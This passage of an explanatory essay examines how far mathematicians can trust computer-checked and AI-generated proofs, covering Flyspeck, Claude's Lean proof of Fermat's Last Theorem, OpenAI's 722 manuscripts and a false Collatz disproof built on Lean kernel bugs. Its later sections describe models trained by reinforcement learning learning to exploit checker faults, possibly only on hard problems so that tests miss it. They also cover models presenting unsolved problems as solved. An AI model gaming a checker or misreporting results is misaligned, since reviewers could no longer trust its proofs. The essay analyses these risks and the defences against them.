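- The hardware has to carry out those instructions. When the Flyspeck team repeated the verification of the inequalities at Radboud University in October 2014, they got identical results.
- The formal statement has to mean what people think it means.

The formal statement of the Kepler conjecture is short enough to check by eye. The statement is that for every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, whenever r is at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains the centres of at most πr³/√18 + cr² balls. If N balls fit inside that sphere, they fill N/r³ of it, because a ball's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius. Dividing the bound by r³ therefore gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as r grows. Balls that stick out of the sphere affect only the second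 term. The team also proved some basic facts about the symbols in the statement, such as a familiar series for π, so that readers could see that the symbols had their usual meanings.

Accepting the Flyspeck proof also requires some trust beyond the kernel. The proof was too large for one session of HOL Light, so the team verified the inequalities in separate sessions and combined the results in a modified version that accepted a theorem from another session if its digital fingerprint matched. Isabelle ran the search for graphs as ordinary compiled code, because putting each step through the kernel would have taken far too long. Somebody then had to translate the resulting theorem into HOL Light by hand. Hales and colleagues consider this translation the most likely place for an error, although it involved no mathematical reasoning.

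Checking these things is the auditor's job, and most of it requires training in the proof assistants rather than expertise in geometry. Mark Adams, who replayed the proof in HOL Zero, argues that the auditor must assume malicious intent, since a user could deliberately exploit a flaw to finish a project on time. HOL Light's record with honest users would not rule out that kind of exploitation.

### Certificates, from seven lines to 200 terabytes

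The multipliers in the example above are a certificate, which is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. A certificate can also show that a set of logical conditions is contradictory. Suppose that a, b and c are statements that may be true or false, and that someone claims lines 1 to 4 cannot all hold:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c
5. a (from 1 and 2)
6. not a (from 3 and 4)
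7. contradiction (from 5 and 6)

Lines 5 to 7 are the certificate, and they use a single rule. If one line contains a letter and another contains its negation, the rule removes both and joins what is left. Lines 1 and 2 contain "b" and "not b", and removing them leaves "a or a", which is just "a". Lines 3 and 4 leave "not a" in the same way, and lines 5 and 6 leave nothing, which is a contradiction. To check this, a program only has to look up the cited lines and apply the rule. If line 6 had been "not b", the program would have rejected it.

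In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a certificate of this general kind to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

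The first half is easy to check, because a computer can take a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and look at every triple. The second half is a claim about every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825, and the number of such colourings has 2,356 digits. Heule, Kullmann and Marek turned it into a logic problem, with a statement for each number that the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives the conditions that at least one of the three is red and at least one is not. A suitable colouring exists only if the conditions for all the triples can hold together. A search on 800 processor cores found in about two days that they cannot.

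The search also produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked. The proof's rules were somewhat more flexible than the one above, but the program still checked it line by line. A person reading twenty characters a second without a break would need more than 300,000 years to finish it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek released a compressed file of 68 gigabytes from which anyone could rebuild the proof.

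The certificate shows that the conditions are contradictory, but not that they correctly express the question about colouring. Luís Cruz-Filipe and two colleagues later used Coq to prove that the translation was right, and checked the contradiction with a program they had also proved correct. The result is about as secure as a computer proof can be, but it offers little insight into why colouring fails at 7,825.

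### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Flyspeck took more than eleven years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a much deeper proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem, in eleven days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it over the following year. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to formalise a modern version in Lean, with £1 million in funding for five years.

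Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude's proof is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The model produced about six billion tokens, or word fragments. Early attempts failed because the agents (copies of Claude working in parallel) lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University that tracks which theorems depend on which. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

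The eleven days do not include the earlier work that Claude built on. Claude started from Mathlib, followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalisation. Buzzard also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

Claude took the place of the large, untrusted part of a proof assistant, and it made mistakes. About 90 minutes before the proof was complete, an agent discovered that a lemma it had approved was false as written, because it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side. Another agent had objected to the lemma. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove it, but a sound kernel would never have accepted a proof.

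Prove2Me's marking of the theorem as proved meant only that each piece followed from the statements of the pieces below it. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The build also derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a bad definition partway through could not have weakened the final theorem. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, confirmed that the proof was of the intended statement and ran it through the kernel again. A second checker, nanoda, which other people had written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

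Anthropic ran all of those checks itself. Buzzard, who had an obvious reason to look for faults, did the outside check. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports that he compiled the code, ran comparator on it and found that "it checks out". Anthropic gave him access to a large machine for this, so the check was not completely independent, but the code is public and others can repeat it. A clean build takes just under six hours on 96 cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, or at most about 560 core-hours. That is much less than Flyspeck needed for its inequalities alone, though few mathematicians have access to such a machine.

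Buzzard thinks the result shows essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure had a correct proof. It is also limited evidence about the reliability of machine-generated proofs. It shows that a true claim can pass even when its proof is this long, which bears on s in the earlier calculation, the share of true claims that pass. Because the claim was true, the result is not evidence about f, the share of false claims that pass.

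Other mathematicians can now rely on a formal proof of the final theorem, but they would find it harder to build on the theorems inside it. The ones with famous names are restricted versions, just strong enough for this argument, and Anthropic warns in its documentation against citing them as the general results. The files have no comments, and about two in five of their statements repeat a statement from another file word for word. After a single update of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Buzzard is continuing his own project, partly to add general definitions to Mathlib and partly to produce a document where people can explore the modern proof.

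### The Stacks Project

In November 2026 the company AxiomMath announced that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects. Johan de Jong of Columbia University began the project in 2005, and many mathematicians have added to it since. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the original has about 7,654 pages and the Lean version about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. These figures come from the company, and its announcement is weaker evidence than a check like Buzzard's.

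An outside check would also be a bigger job than it was for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had one target statement, which is a line long and uses only ideas taught in school, and oddly phrased lemmas along the way didn't affect the final theorem. People consult the Stacks Project for its individual lemmas and definitions, so someone would have to compare thousands of formal versions with the original text.

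## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and trust in a model's track record

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model in a public GitHub repository. Fewer than half of the main results came with a formal proof. For the others, a mathematician has to read the argument or rely on what is known about the model's reliability.

### The release and its first corrections

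OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, and it sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family may hold supporting arguments, other proofs of its main result or results that follow from it, so there are far fewer discoveries than manuscripts. Most results came from one fixed procedure. Exceptions included a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose text people edited for readability. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and says it consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release.

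Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. Formalising a result can be much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May, its argument was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* attributes the length mainly to a deep theorem that the argument uses and that nobody had yet formalised.

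OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These changes range from serious to trivial, and it is unclear how many of the fourteen had a fault that mattered. OpenAI has promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

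The figures in the press had not changed by the end of November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gives three withdrawals and 42% formalised, though it may be repeating the October numbers. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a random sample, but some mathematicians have given individual impressions. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts connected with number theory and found only seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

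### How the model differs from earlier programs

People wrote the rules that Appel and Haken's program and HOL Light's kernel follow, but the procedure OpenAI's model follows came from training, which adjusted a huge collection of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs scored well. Duede and Davey point out that the training procedure is well understood, since students on a first course in machine learning write versions of it themselves. To explain why the trained model is not, they borrow two terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know and understand the procedure it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out that procedure. The four-colour program was transparent in both senses, although nobody could survey its full run. A trained model is transparent in neither sense, because even people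 who have the weights cannot work out from them what procedure turns a problem into a proof.

OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. These may help a reader see where an idea came from, but they only condense what the model wrote while working and don't explain why it wrote that.

When Appel and Haken's program could not show that a configuration was reducible, it ran out of time, and they tried another. A language model that cannot solve a problem may still produce several pages that look like a solution. thezvi quotes an instruction in the prompt to present a full solution even if the problem was open, which presumably made the model less likely to stop and report failure. The quality of the writing is not much of a guide to correctness either, since the badly written manuscripts that annoyed Bauerschmidt may well be correct and a well-written one can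 contain a sign error.

A third difference is the range of problems on which the system works. The reducibility program ran the same procedure on a ring of fourteen countries as on a ring of six, only for longer, so someone who understood why it worked on small rings knew why it would work on large ones. A learned system that is very good at combinatorics may be much worse at algebraic geometry, and its designers have to find where its reliability falls off by testing it, because they can't deduce it.

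### Duede and Davey's argument

These differences matter to Duede and Davey because they use Burge's notion of entitlement to explain what Appel and Haken knew. On their reading, entitlement covers rational resources such as memory, which people use in reasoning. It does not cover empirical resources such as a thermometer, because trusting a thermometer goes beyond reasoning.

Duede and Davey think a program can be a rational resource if it carries out reasoning that people could do themselves and its users understand what it is doing. They call such a program mathematically transparent. Appel and Haken, for example, could in principle have said at any moment which map the computer was considering and how far it had got. Users of a transparent program infer the theorem from the reasoning it has done for them, without using "computers are reliable" as a premise. Appel and Haken did have to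 test their program, but Duede and Davey think the tests only established that it was able to do the reasoning, and that the reasoning itself was the ground for the theorem.

A trained model is not mathematically transparent, so the entitlement does not extend to it. If a model outputs that a theorem is true but gives no proof, we have at most inductive grounds for believing the theorem, as with their imaginary neural network. Even a readable proof gives us knowledge only after someone has checked it.

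For proofs too long to read, Duede and Davey turn to a proof checker, which is mathematically transparent. Its users can say, for example, that it is checking whether inference 15,435 correctly applies a particular rule. This entitles them to accept its report that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. So a mathematician can have a priori knowledge of a theorem even if an opaque system found the proof and no human could read it.

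Under this argument, OpenAI's results would fall into two groups. Mathematicians can rely on Lean's kernel for the results with Lean proofs, provided that the formal statements match the intended claims. For the others, somebody has to read the manuscript, or the field has only the model's track record to rely on.

Philosophers who reject Burge's account of entitlement, as many do, should still want a checker attached to the model. They will say that people trust Lean's kernel for empirical reasons, but the empirical grounds for trusting a small program that applies stated rules are much better than the grounds for trusting the model. Duede and Davey need Burge only for the further claim that the resulting knowledge is a priori.

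### Human minds are opaque too

No one can inspect the workings of a mathematician's brain, and mathematicians often can't say where an idea came from. If we shouldn't trust a model's results because we can't see how it produced them, it would seem that we shouldn't trust a colleague's results either.

Duede and Davey take part of an answer from Burge, who imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to understand. A long run of correct results would give other people inductive grounds for believing the genius, but not the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken got from their program. Duede and Davey add that they would not call a belief held on those grounds mathematical knowledge, so they hold people and machines to the same standard.

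Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who died in 1920, was much like this genius. He filled notebooks with thousands of formulas and gave proofs for very few of them. Most turned out to be right, but mathematicians still spent decades proving them before treating them as theorems. They had reason to be careful, since some of his early claims about the distribution of prime numbers were false.

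The case of an ordinary colleague is harder for Duede and Davey to deal with. Suppose a number theorist has two unread manuscripts, one by a colleague she respects and one by OpenAI's model. Burge would let her accept the colleague's theorem on trust, because the colleague is a rational source. Duede and Davey need a reason why she can't do the same with the model's. They could say that she knows how her colleague checked the proof because she checks her own the same way, but she can't observe her colleague doing it. A model trained on a vast number of human proofs might also be doing something similar, and nobody knows enough about its workings to rule that out.

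So the objection has some force, because hidden inner workings can't be enough to disqualify a source's word. But the number theorist does have long experience of how mathematicians go wrong. She knows that her colleague is careful with estimates but careless with signs, that he would be embarrassed to withdraw a paper, and that she can call him about a step she doubts. Those are good reasons to treat the two manuscripts differently, but they are inductive and practical, and they could weaken as people gain experience with models.

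Her field would not accept a major theorem on the colleague's word anyway. Wiles had an excellent reputation in 1993, and the gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was found because he had to hand over the text.

### What a run of clean checks shows

If all the evidence for a result is inductive, its strength depends on how many of the model's proofs people have checked. Let e be the share of its proofs that are wrong. If someone picks n of them at random, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose that all n do turn out to be correct. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

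(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The figures in the Kepler example came from this rule. A source that was wrong more than about 1% of the time would pass all 300 random checks less than one time in twenty.

The bound falls slowly as the number of checks goes up. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 checks with no errors, more than forty times the number of manuscripts OpenAI released. Even 300 checks would take one referee nearly six years if each took a week. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

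Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how people use the result. It may be lower than the error rate in the published literature. But if a proof relies on a hundred such results and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%.

There is no random sample of OpenAI's manuscripts, only a list of corrections. Three of the 722 were withdrawn, so the error rate is at least 0.4%, unless a withdrawal was itself a mistake. The faults in those three came to light within a day, and nobody has said how many manuscripts anyone had read properly by then. The error rate among the manuscripts they read would be 0.4% if readers had read all 722, but 10% if they had read only thirty.

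The three withdrawals also came from one sign error. The rule of three assumes independent checks, but manuscripts in the same family may share a lemma and therefore a mistake. An auditor would do better to sample families than individual manuscripts.

### Selection and the reference class

The manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They are therefore not a random sample of what the model produces. Even if each of the 372 families answers a different problem, together they answer only about 9% of the 4,000 problems posed.

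The meaning of the record depends on what happened with the other 91% of problems. If the model reported that it had failed on them, its claim to have a proof would be strong evidence that it had one. But if it produced a supposed proof for nearly every problem, and people or other programs rejected most of them, then its claims were usually wrong and the record shows how well the sorting process worked. A mathematician who later uses the same model without that process could not rely on the record. Infobae reports that Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI did publish statistics on the number of problems attempted, which it had not done in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the August results "a selection of ten results", and the programmer Willison (2026) remarked at the time that the company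 had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

OpenAI's first attempt at First Proof, in February 2026, was better evidence in this respect. Other mathematicians had chosen the ten problems, and the company ran its model on all ten and shared the attempts, as it explains in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Ten is a small number, though. Even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because the approximation is rough when n is small.)

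The Lean proofs also introduce a selection effect. A sound kernel never accepts a wrong proof, so the formalised results will be free of invalid steps however unreliable the model is. Their clean record therefore doesn't carry over to the rest, and if anything makes the rest look slightly worse. If 5% of the 372 main results were wrong, that would be about 19. None of them could be among the 156 with correct Lean proofs, so all would be among the other 216, where the error rate would be nearly 9%. As OpenAI formalises more results, those left over will include a growing share of wrong ones, along with correct ones that depend on mathematics nobody has put into Lean.

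Even an auditor who solved these problems and checked a proper random sample would have to decide which record is relevant to the next result. This is the reference class problem. A manuscript can be at once an output of this model, a paper in number theory, a proof longer than fifty pages, and a claim about a famous conjecture, and the model may have a different error rate in each class. If 290 of 300 clean checks were in combinatorics and ten in algebraic geometry, the 1% bound would be misleading for the next paper in algebraic geometry, because the ten relevant checks would allow an error rate of up to 26%. Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases, and the results people most want to rely on are unusual almost by definition.

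OpenAI did not use its fixed procedure for the result on the Riemann zeta function, for example, so even a large audit of the ordinary results would be weak evidence about that one. An audit of one version of the model would also be weak evidence about the next, since further training can change how the model behaves on every kind of problem. A confidence score for each output, like those AlphaFold gives with its protein structure predictions, would help if somebody had shown that the scores were accurate on the relevant kind of problem.

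People also have to agree on what counts as a success. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that it had found papers in which other people had already solved them. Those ten cases were no evidence that the model could prove theorems, though for a mathematician who only wanted to use the theorems, an existing paper may have been better than a new proof. A record that mixes up whether results are new with whether they are correct is not much use for judging the model's ability or for deciding whether to use its results.

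### Fallis's challenge

These difficulties all concern how well people can know a model's error rate. Another question is whether they should accept its results without reproducing them if they knew the rate exactly and it was tiny. The philosopher Don Fallis asked a similar question in "The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof" (1997), using tests for prime numbers as an example.

One such test, applied to 25, starts by subtracting 1 and halving until the result is odd, which gives 24, 12, 6 and 3. It then takes a random number a from 1 to 24 and finds the remainders when a³, a⁶ and a¹² are divided by 25. If 25 were prime, either a³ would leave 1 or one of the three would leave 24. For a = 2 the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, which proves that 25 is not prime. For a = 7 the first two are 18 and 24, so 25 passes. An unlucky choice of a can therefore let a composite number (one that is not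 prime) pass, but for 25 only 1, 7, 18 and 24 do so.

Michael Rabin, an Israeli computer scientist, proved that for any odd composite number at most a quarter of the choices have this effect. With k independent random choices, the chance that such a number passes every time is therefore at most 4^(−k), which is less than one in a million after ten rounds and less than one in 10³⁰ after fifty.

This is far better evidence than any model's track record. In the earlier calculation, f was the share of false claims that pass. Here a theorem shows that f is at most 4^(−k), so it doesn't have to be estimated from past cases. The bound also doesn't depend on a choice of reference class, because it holds for every odd composite number. Only the choice of a has to be random.

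Yet mathematicians do not count fifty successful rounds as a proof that a number is prime. Fallis thinks they have no good epistemic reason for this, meaning none to do with finding out what is true. They accept long and complicated proofs, proofs with steps left out, and proofs that depend on computers, and each of these surely carries a greater risk of error than one in 10³⁰. They accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. They also cannot consistently reject the test for failing to explain why the number is prime, because they have accepted proofs that explain very little, such as the 200-terabyte one about Pythagorean triples.

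### Easwaran's reply

Kenny Easwaran defends the mathematicians in "Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability" (2009). He thinks a proof has to be transferable, which means that an expert who considers each step will be convinced without needing to know where the steps came from.

The primality test lacks this property. If an author writes down fifty values of a and the calculation for each, a reader can redo every calculation, but she can't tell from the page whether the author chose the values at random. A dishonest author who wanted 25 to look prime could have listed only 7, 18 and 24. To be convinced, the reader has to trust the author's account of how he chose the values. An ordinary proof doesn't require this trust, because if each step follows, the proof is valid even if its author was dishonest or was a language model.

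Easwaran's standard also fits how mathematicians treat long proofs. A proof with gaps can still be transferable if experts can fill them. The standard explains why the referees of the Kepler conjecture could be 99% certain and still decline to certify the proof. Part of their confidence came from how well the spot checks had gone, which is evidence a reader would not find in the proof's steps.

The distinction is less clear for proofs that only a computer can check. An expert doesn't consider each step of a proof with millions of lines, but runs a checker and relies on the result. She could also run the primality test on her own computer, with random values she chose herself, and then she wouldn't need the author's word either. Jeffrey Jackson argues in "Randomized Arguments Are Transferable" (2009) that probabilistic arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Still, a formal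 proof contains every step, so two people who check it are checking the same argument and either can point to the line where it fails, whereas two people who run the primality test with different random values share only the method and the result. That seems a good reason to call only the formal argument a proof, but not much of a reason to doubt that the number is prime.

Easwaran's standard allows a proof to have an opaque author. An expert can work through each of OpenAI's manuscripts, and if the argument holds up, she has a proof. A track record can't replace that check because it is information about the source, not the argument. Outsiders also can't gather that information themselves while the model remains unreleased, so anyone who relied on it would largely be trusting OpenAI.

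Fallis is still right that evidence can justify belief without being a proof. A number theorist with good inductive evidence for one of the 216 unformalised results could reasonably spend a year on work that depends on it. She should state the result as an assumption in her theorem, as her colleagues did for decades with the Riemann hypothesis, so that readers know what to discard if it turns out to be false.

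## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who works on proof checkers, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, which he had produced with the help of an AI model. The proof was wrong, although it had no unfinished steps and added no axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, the independent checker that Anthropic later ran on Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

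Duede and Davey would remedy a model's opacity by having a transparent program check its proofs. In this case, two such programs checked a proof and accepted it.

### Two unrelated faults

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the fullest account, a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but a version from the week before had an unrelated bug. Kumar's proof used both bugs. The part that the kernel didn't check contained an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

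Writing ordinary mathematics would not have exposed the kernel's fault, because Lean's front end, which turns what a user types into definitions for the kernel, would have caught the bad expression. Getting past the front end took a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers posted a repair an hour later and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault separately, and its developers had repaired it a week earlier. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a proof could exploit the kernel's fault even if the user ran comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people one doesn't trust.

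Gopinathan's contradiction was stronger evidence of a faulty checker than the disproof was, because the Collatz conjecture is unsolved and a disproof, though very surprising, could be correct. A proof of a contradiction can only mean that something is wrong with the checker, and it makes all the checker's other results worthless. Suppose a checker has accepted both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement, such as "7 is even". "P or Q" follows from P, and Q follows from "P or Q" and not-P. Each step uses a standard rule, so the checker has to accept Q, and it would accept not-Q for the same reason. Kumar could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture in the same way, so his disproof is not evidence for or against it.

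*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that he and others have proved sound, so he had a commercial reason to discredit checkers without such a proof, but the fault was real. The post also reports that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat in it.

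### Coincidence, prior knowledge or stronger models

Oddly, the proof depended on two faults that people found within about a week of each other. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO and reviewed the repair, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find faults like the one in the kernel.

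Some evidence supports Breitner's explanation. Three days before Kumar published his proof, the developers released a fix for a different kernel fault. Patrick Hulin had found that fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.1. People found more faults in August, but they were also looking harder by then, so the models' abilities don't fully explain the later discoveries.

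Greater capability would explain why so many faults were found that summer, but not how the proof came to rely on nanoda's fault as well as the kernel's. Either Kumar or the model knew about nanoda's fault from the report, or one of them found it independently. A record of what the model had read would help show which, but the passages from the postmortem don't include one.

### The faults found afterwards

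Until 2026 Lean's kernel had a good reputation. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness fault (one that lets a false proof through) in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. The developers kept that kernel for Lean 4 but added features, mostly for speed, which introduced some faults. The additions included arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types (roughly, data types defined using other types that contain them) and primitive projections, which extract one component from a compound object. The same three features were involved in the 2026 problems. Kumar used a gap in the handling of nested types, nanoda's fault concerned projections, and in August the developers stopped supporting old versions of an arithmetic library that could give wrong answers.

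The 10 August release notes for Lean 4.33.0 list five confirmed soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of them could let a false proof past comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more that he had found with the company's internal models, and the developers fixed them in a release on 21 August. Lean's notes for that release also record how other checkers performed. The table compares nanoda with lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself.

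| Fault in the official kernel | Repaired | Did nanoda share it? | Did lean4lean share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on a kind of definition (the Collatz case) | 28 July | No, but an older version had a different fault | Yes |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Yes | Probably not |
| Answers that depended on earlier queries | 21 August | No | Not reported |
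| Memory error on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | 21 August | No | Not reported |

Lean4lean had the July fault because its programmers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Nanoda had one of the August faults even though Chris Bailey wrote it separately in another language. Neither checker alone would have caught all four faults, but someone who ran up-to-date versions of both would have, as long as lean4lean really lacks the August fault that nanoda had.

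In September the security company Trail of Bits found another fault, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking an invalid proof of the theorem as checked.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one flawed proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent. Both will accept one flawed proof in 100 million. Mathematicians submitting their own work would probably never see this happen. But if a program tries a billion flawed proofs, about ten should pass both checkers. A third such checker would cut the expected number to 0.001.

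These figures depend heavily on the two checkers' errors being independent. If the checkers' programmers made some of the same mistakes, the second checker might accept one in 100 of the flawed proofs that the first accepts, rather than one in 10,000. The two together would then accept one flawed proof in a million, and a billion attempts would produce about a thousand false proofs that pass both.

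Nanoda shared one of Selsam's three faults. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often the checkers fail together, since they are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 90%, and they were not a random sample. But even 1% would be a hundred times the rate expected in this example if the checkers failed independently.

Kumar's proof passed two checkers whose faults were unrelated. Multiplying their error rates would have been misleading, because that assumes flawed proofs occur independently of the checkers' weaknesses, and this proof fitted both. When someone is trying to deceive the checkers, it is more useful to estimate the chance that each has a fault the deceiver knows about and can combine with the others. If that chance is 20% for each checker, independently, it is 4% for two and 0.8% for three. By this calculation, extra checkers still help a great deal, but the 20% rises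 with a longer search for faults or the use of an old version whose faults have been published.

### Proofs selected for acceptance

A checker normally gives the same verdict each time it checks the same proof, so its error rate depends on which flawed proofs people give it. Human authors forget a case or apply a lemma where it doesn't hold, and a kernel with a gap in some obscure kind of definition will still reject those mistakes. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three of Selsam's faults require deliberately constructed input. Years of honest use are therefore weak evidence that a checker will reject flawed proofs from a source that searches for gaps.

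An AI system can become such a source without anyone intending it. One way to train a model to write proofs is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, a proof that exploits a fault gets the same reward as a valid one. Most attempts will never exploit a fault, but if one does, training makes the model more likely to do it again. When a statement is false, or too hard for the model to prove validly, exploiting a fault is the only way to get the reward. And since any statement follows from a contradiction, a model that has learned to derive one can use it on every problem.

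Developers can test for this by giving the model statements they know to be false. If the checker accepts a proof of any of them, there is a fault. This test would catch a model that used the trick indiscriminately, but it might miss one that used it only on hard unsolved problems, where people most want to rely on the checker.

The LessWrong post about Kumar's proof announces a $256 bet between its writers, who call themselves Max and Thomas, on how serious the danger is. They are betting on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a fault in Lean or a formal statement that differs subtly from the intended one.

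Max, who has worked in formal methods and computer security, is betting that it will happen. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason to expect Lean to be an exception. He also says it is unclear whether OpenAI went looking for all the faults it reported or came across some when its models cheated in training.

Thomas, who reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects models to find more faults and exploit them, but he doubts they can hide the exploits from people for long. An exploit needs unusual code, which reviewers know to look for, and it tends to fail when someone examines the proof in a different way. For example, when someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside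 a very large proof, since models can now produce 100 million lines of code.

His argument is convincing for a proof that experts already doubt. It is less reassuring if mathematicians get used to accepting hundreds of machine-checked proofs at a time, because careful inspection by specialists is the step they would then be most likely to skip.

### More checkers, proved checkers and exported proofs

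After the July fault, the Lean FRO promised to pay for more testing and more separately written checkers. Breitner had already set up a public site for comparing checkers in January. Its tests include valid proofs that a checker should accept and flawed ones that it should reject. A user noted in Breitner's discussion thread, *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), on the day it began, that nanoda was wrongly accepting one of the test cases. Lean's developers explained in slides from June 2026 that the site is meant to expose faults that might go unnoticed in a checker run alone, since at least one checker must be faulty when two disagree.

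Not all the checkers on the site are independent of each other. Nanobruijn began as a copy of nanoda's code, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, so it may have inherited nanoda's mistakes. But kiota was written from scratch, and Lean Kernel Arena describes it as "Not a nanoda fork". The tests are also public, so developers can fix a checker until it passes them. A perfect score is good evidence that a checker no longer has the faults people have turned into tests, but much weaker evidence that it has no undiscovered faults.

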